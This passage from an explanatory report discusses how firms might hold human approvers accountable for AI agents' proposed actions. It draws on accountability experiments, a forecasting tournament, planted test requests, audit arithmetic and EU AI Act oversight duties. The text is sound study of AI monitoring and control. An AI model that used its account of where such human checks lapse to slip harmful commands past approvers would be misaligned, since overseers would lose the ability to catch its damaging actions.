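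These officers resemble Elish's operators more closely than anyone in the experiments does, because they faced customers' displeasure over results they could not control. They were not approvers, because they could not say no. But an approver who has only ten seconds to use a veto isn't much better off, and she too might write whatever reason a reviewer would find plausible. The researchers don't claim that everyone reacts this way, and recruiters at a consumer goods company in the same project welcomed their AI tool.

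People with a real choice may prefer not to know too much about it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers. They saw pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans, with each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. An AI rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its advice or approve both loans, and could look at an explanation of the rating before deciding.

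Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) found that participants were more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation showed that it had penalised women or non-white borrowers. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment still wanted the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided them less when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. These participants apparently wanted to avoid learning that a profitable choice was unfair.

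Chan's participants earned bonuses and did not have to justify anything, so his results don't show what accountability would do. It could make ignorance more attractive, because someone who never opened the explanation can more easily say "I followed the system." Lawyers who filed invented citations also pleaded ignorance. That excuse would fail if a reviewer asked whether the approver had opened the file and could check the answer in a log.

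Moral discomfort is probably a smaller problem with database commands than with loans, although an approver might still avoid a file that could delay Friday's release. In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. That problem could affect any approver, even one with no motive to avoid the explanations.

### From stated blame to real punishment

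The researchers randomly assigned the stories in the juror experiments, so we can be fairly confident that an AI's advice changes how people judge a doctor. The experiments don't reliably show how large the effect is. Following the AI protected the doctor three times as much in one American sample as in another that read nearly the same story. Mock jurors also decide alone within minutes and hear no expert witnesses, and their verdicts don't affect a real doctor. Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice claims settle before trial, although the expected verdict still influences the settlement.

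A person's total risk also depends on how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's standard advice will hurt a patient. A jury might forgive her for following it, but rejecting it could still be safer for her because it may prevent the injury and therefore a lawsuit. The same applies to an approver who has confirmed that the address is live.

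A larger gap for employers is that every juror experiment began with an injured patient. A needless refusal usually delays a release and irritates a colleague, and none of these experiments measured the blame for that. They therefore provide some evidence about b1 and very little about b2. The German managers' examples suggest that fear of everyday conflict can change decisions, but a survey can't measure that fear on the same scale as a lawsuit.

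An employer could learn more from its own history by looking up what happened to the last few people who approved a damaging change and to those who held up a harmless one. Its approvers have probably already drawn conclusions from the same cases.

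## Answering for the process or for the outcome

An employer can hold approvers accountable for how they made a decision or for how it turned out. If an approver allowed an AI to run a database command, for example, the employer could ask how the approver checked the command, or wait to see whether it damaged the database. Most early experiments supported accountability for the process, but a large forecasting study later supported accountability for the outcome.

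### Laboratory results that favour process

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing project. According to Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, people who had to answer for how they decided became less committed to the losing course of action, while people who had to answer for the results became more committed. Simonson and Staw's explanation is that someone who is evaluated on results needs her earlier decision to succeed. If she expects credit for sound reasoning whatever happens, she can admit that the project is failing. By the same logic, an approver who has accepted an agent's plan might find it easier to stop the plan later if her reviewer asks only how she checked each step.

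However, this result may not be real. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect, then put more accountability pressure on participants and again found none.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two kinds of accountability in 1996, using tasks that asked people to judge probabilities. Process accountability made people use more of the available information, whether or not it was relevant, while outcome accountability had only harmful effects. Sluga notes that the two groups did not differ in how much information they acquired. Process accountability therefore seems to have changed how people used the information they had, rather than how much they looked for. That would do little to help an approver whose screen does not show the address.

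De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgment in a simple task but gave no advantage in a complex one. Participants predicted the popularity of phones from visible features such as colour and shape, and learned from feedback. In the simple task, each feature raised or lowered a phone's popularity independently of the others. In the complex task, the effect of one feature depended on another.

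The database command is more like the complex version. The comparison tool is usually harmless, and so are most commands that mention the live address, but the two together are dangerous. An approver who conscientiously noted "routine tool, familiar address" would have considered both features and still missed the problem. Unlike De Langhe's participants, though, she can read the tool's documentation instead of having to learn from experience that the combination is dangerous.

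Sluga repeated the simple version and found an effect about half as large, with much weaker statistical evidence. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, describes an eye-tracking study in which a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes. But Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found in two experiments that neither kind of accountability changed how strongly people avoided losses. Overall, the laboratory evidence leans towards process accountability, but it doesn't give employers reason to expect a large or dependable benefit.

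### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, objected that almost all these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which chance played little part. Their own experiment lasted ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. They recruited 1,850 people, most of them American and highly educated, to forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

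All the forecasters took the same 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their process, or for both equally. Half of a forecaster's process score came from her behaviour, such as how often she updated her forecasts and how many links she cited. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful her written reasons were.

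The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2.

| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Share of readings that made a reader change a forecast |
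|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

*Results from Chang and colleagues. The last column concerns forecasters' written reasons.*

Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did best. On early questions, individuals in this group were about as accurate as individuals held accountable for their process, but the accuracy group's lead grew during the tournament. The overall difference between individuals in the two groups was small, about 0.018 on the Brier score, and it was not statistically reliable on another measure of error.

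A separate group that answered to nobody did much worse, with an error of 0.411. Chang and colleagues warn that this group was not comparable, because they recruited it differently and gave it no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the higher error, since untrained forecasters who answered for accuracy did as well as trained ones.

Process accountability helped forecasters share what they knew. Their written reasons were more likely to change a reader's mind, and 85% of those changes made the reader more accurate. However, the average improvement per change was no larger than when the writer was accountable only for accuracy, so there is no sign that process accountability made the reasons more correct.

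The process rules were not obviously bad. Chang and colleagues used three earlier years of data to choose which behaviours to score, and in every group, people who reported using the course's guidelines made better forecasts. Perhaps scoring people on good habits encourages them to display those habits in ways that do little for accuracy, such as adding an extra link to a comment. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, though, and they acknowledge that a better one might have outperformed outcome accountability.

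### Why the tournament and the laboratory disagree

The most likely explanation is a combination of feedback, repetition and noise. In a single laboratory session, people who answer for results have no time to find out what works, so the pressure may only make them anxious. Forecasters in the tournament had ten months, with about three questions settled each month, and the answers were never in dispute. Chance affected the events enough that following the rules did not guarantee a good forecast, but forecasters could still learn from their results.

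Both groups learned how their questions turned out, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference. Answering for results may have given the outcome group more reason to learn from them. Chang and colleagues think outcome accountability also left people free to experiment, while those who answered for process stuck to standard practice. However, *What I do or how I do it* (2021), which combines two surveys with a laboratory experiment, reports that process accountability increased exploration and outcome accountability reduced it.

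An approver's work is as repetitive as the tournament, but her feedback is far worse. Suppose she handles 200 proposals a week, 5% of them are bad, and an auditor investigates a random 10%. The auditor looks at 20 proposals a week and finds one bad one on average, but in more than a third of weeks he finds none. After a 12-week quarter he has found about 12 bad proposals. If her true catch rate is 80%, there is a one in five chance that she caught eight or fewer of those 12, which would put her measured rate at 67% or lower. If only one proposal in 200 is bad, the auditor finds one every ten weeks on average.

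These figures depend on the auditor being able to recognise a bad proposal straight away. If the harm appears only months later, the approver will hardly remember the proposal.

Tetlock and Mellers use a simple economic model to show how employees respond when luck matters this much. An employee produces y = a + e, where a is her effort and e is luck, and she earns w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. The more her output depends on luck, the more she prefers a secure salary to a high bonus rate. Even a careful approver would have good reason to look for another job if her appraisal depended on one or two audited mistakes.

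A firm that asks about process can also learn from near misses, which are probably more common than disasters. Markman and Tetlock had 51 students make four stock investments, and arranged for each student to have a clear win, a clear loss, a near win and a near loss. Compared with students who answered for results, those who answered for their process were less satisfied with their decisions after nearly losing, and put less money into investments that had nearly failed.

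Suppose an approver accepts the database command, but the tool crashes before it empties anything. A reviewer who judges only outcomes would find no harm, while one who judges the process would ask why she hadn't looked up the address. The experiment was small, and some of the students may have overreacted to chance, but an approver who nearly loses a database usually does learn something from it.

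### How each kind of accountability goes wrong

Tetlock and Mellers give other reasons for preferring process. Blaming people for results they couldn't control is unfair and demoralising, and people who answer for results find ways to manipulate the measures used to judge them. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. These tricks kept earnings rising steadily but cost the company money.

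Tetlock and Mellers point out that anyone can forecast summer weather in Phoenix, Arizona, by always predicting no rain. An approver could similarly raise her score with easy cases by having the agent split a simple job into twenty harmless requests.

They also set out the case against process accountability, which is that it can become a ritual that protects an organisation from awkward questions, and that people may put their effort into looking rigorous. For example, a firm might require approvers to note which database a command will touch. In the first week, approvers look it up. By the third month, they may be pasting in "target checked, scratch database" 200 times a week without checking, and a reviewer who reads only the notes will find nothing wrong.

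Holding approvers accountable for outcomes can expose reviews that consist only of pasting in a note, because one of those notes will eventually be attached to a command that emptied the live database. It also leaves approvers free to find better methods than the official ones, and it can protect dissenters. If an approver refuses a change that everyone else wants and an investigation shows that she was right, her employer has a reason to reward her, even if her colleagues thought she was being difficult.

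Firms can hold approvers accountable for both process and outcome. Tetlock and Mellers describe a system in finance called RAROC (risk-adjusted return on capital), which pays traders more for higher returns but limits the risks they can take. A trader who breaks the limits can lose her job even if she makes a large profit. Similarly, a firm could treat approving a deletion without opening the configuration file as a breach, regardless of the outcome, and otherwise judge approvers by the bad proposals they catch and the sound ones they let through. The mixed system in the tournament gives some support for this approach. Individuals under it were about as accurate as those who answered only for accuracy, and their written reasons were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

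### Planting proposals with known answers

If an employer wants to judge approvers by outcomes but sees too few of them, it can create some. It can occasionally insert a request it knows is bad, as the vendor in Anthropic's study did once with each tester, and block the command if the approver accepts it. It can also insert sound requests that look alarming. Because the employer already knows the right answers, it can tell the approver the same day whether she was right.

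If a firm plants five bad requests a week, it has 60 by the end of the quarter, compared with 12 from audits. For an approver whose true catch rate is 80%, the larger sample cuts the margin of error in her measured rate from about 23 percentage points to about 10. The planted requests also give her feedback closer to what forecasters had in the tournament. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that even one round of feedback can substantially improve how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

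Secret tests have foreseeable drawbacks, although none of the process and outcome experiments described here measured them. One is loss of trust, because staff can easily take a secret test as a sign that their employer expects them to fail. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* criticises researchers for ignoring what a form of accountability signals about how evaluators see the people they evaluate. The firm could try to preserve trust by announcing the tests and, at first, using the results only for training, but approvers would then start looking for the tests.

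Approvers might learn to spot the planted requests. A planted request could mention a table nobody uses or arrive when the agent is supposed to be doing something else, and colleagues can warn one another. An approver who recognises the tests will catch nearly all of them while missing real problems. The firm could make tests harder to spot by changing one detail of a real request, such as replacing the scratch database's address with the live one.

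Approvers may also learn to catch only the kinds of problems the firm plants. If every planted request has a wrong address, they will read addresses carefully and ignore a script that corrupts records. This risk is greatest when real problems are rare. If an approver reviews 200 real proposals a week, one of which is bad on average, and the firm plants five more bad ones, then five of every six bad proposals she sees are tests, and it makes sense for her to adapt to them. A firm could base the tests on its own past accidents and keep varying them, then compare her test results with what the auditor finds in real work.

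### Setting up the review

Having the approver write her reason before she clicks has the clearest experimental support of the practical choices. In the 1989 experiment, people facing an unknown audience thought in more complex ways if they wrote before committing themselves. It is an inference that this would help anyone notice a wrong address. The tournament results suggest that reviewers should be wary of well-written reasons, since the process group's reasons were more persuasive but no more useful each time they persuaded someone. A short factual answer, such as the name of the database that will be emptied, is easier to check than a paragraph. At 30 seconds each, 200 answers a week take 100 minutes, so a firm might ask only about commands that change or delete live data.

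Firms also have to choose who reads the approver's answers. Experiments support using a reviewer whose preferences the approver doesn't know, but the reviewers in those experiments were strangers, and a randomly chosen colleague may not have the same effect. Tetlock and Mellers warn that supervisors' ideas about the right outcome can affect how they judge someone's process. A reviewer who knows that the database was lost will probably find fault with the check, so he should score it before he learns what happened. In the tournament, an average of about 11 people rated each written reason, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters. Few firms could do that, but they could have two reviewers score the same sample of decisions to see how much an approver's score depends on who reads her answers.

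An employer must also decide how much to blame approvers for a bad approval and how much for a needless refusal. The drug experiment showed that accountable people can become too cautious about changes that might create victims, and the earlier worked example showed why blame should reflect how serious each error is. Nobody has tested how approvers respond to a set ratio of blame between the two errors. Tetlock and Mellers recommend telling people how many false alarms the organisation will tolerate to avoid one miss. For example, a firm could tell approvers that it would accept ten needless refusals to prevent one bad approval.

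The firm must then find the needless refusals. Tetlock and Mellers note that if a government rejects a policy, nobody can be sure whether the forecast of its effects was right. But a firm can often check what a refused command would have done by running it on a copy of the database.

How often to audit depends more on arithmetic than on evidence. In the earlier example, checking was worth the approver's effort only if the firm audited more than about 28% of decisions, so a 10% audit would leave her approving everything unread. Planted requests can make checking worthwhile even at that lower rate, but only if the firm also looks at refusals. Suppose it adds two bad requests to her 200 proposals, audits 10% of what she approves, and blames her as much for approving a test as for approving a real bad proposal. With the other numbers unchanged, her average blame and effort per proposal, added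 together, would be as follows.

| What the approver does | Firm audits 10% of refusals | Firm audits 20% of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Refuses everything | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Checks each proposal | 0.134 | 0.139 |

With a 10% audit of refusals, the tests make refusing everything her best choice. With a 20% audit, her best choice is to check. If she checks, the auditor reads about 22 proposals a week, compared with 57 under a 28% audit without tests. The exact figures depend on invented costs and assume that she knows the audit rates and doesn't recognise the tests. But planting only bad requests always makes refusal more attractive, so a firm that does this needs some way to catch unnecessary refusals.

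The last choice is how many proposals each person handles. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but it could not separate fatigue from other explanations. A firm could learn more by planting requests at random times of day and comparing the same person's results in the morning and afternoon. Hiring more approvers would lighten each person's load but also give each less practice. If four people share the 200 proposals, each sees only two or three bad ones a week.

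It may be better to automate routine checks entirely. Chang and colleagues observe that the more concisely an organisation can define its process guidelines, the easier it is to transfer the job to an algorithm. A few lines of code could enforce a guideline such as "Never let this tool use the live address as its scratch database". Approvers would then have more time for proposals that no simple rule covers.

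### How large a trial would have to be

An employer or researcher could test these choices by giving half the approvers the new arrangement and comparing catch rates. Suppose each approver receives one planted bad request, the current catch rate is 14%, about what Anthropic's study found, and the researchers hope to double it to 28%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

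n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.28 × 0.72) / (0.28 − 0.14)² ≈ 129.

That means about 130 approvers per group, or 260 in all. To detect a smaller improvement, from 14% to 21%, each group would need almost 460.

Planting several requests per person reduces the number of approvers needed, but not in proportion, because a careless approver tends to miss more than one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.2, planting ten requests per person lowers the requirement from about 130 approvers per group to 36. Adding more requests could not lower it below about 26.

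A firm with 20 approvers therefore can't run this trial alone. It could instead compare each approver's decisions before and after the change, or join with other firms. Either way, the researchers should also count how often approvers refuse sound proposals.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

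These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes that mainly delayed them, in the view of Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the human oversight duties have not changed, but that the deadline for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The list covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The deadline for other high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products, is August 2028. An agent that reworks the database behind an ordinary company's website would probably not count as high-risk.

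Both articles make organisations answerable, but neither requires the overseer to justify her decisions to anyone. A deployer could comply by appointing a competent person and never asking her to explain a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in the duties, because the provider must enable awareness of automation bias but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Awareness may not be enough, since the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment led to more checking but not to better choices.

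Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because a court may be unable to tell what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should answer for meeting them. Deployers could supply some of the missing evidence by planting proposals for which they know the right answer, but only for the kinds of mistake they had thought to plant.
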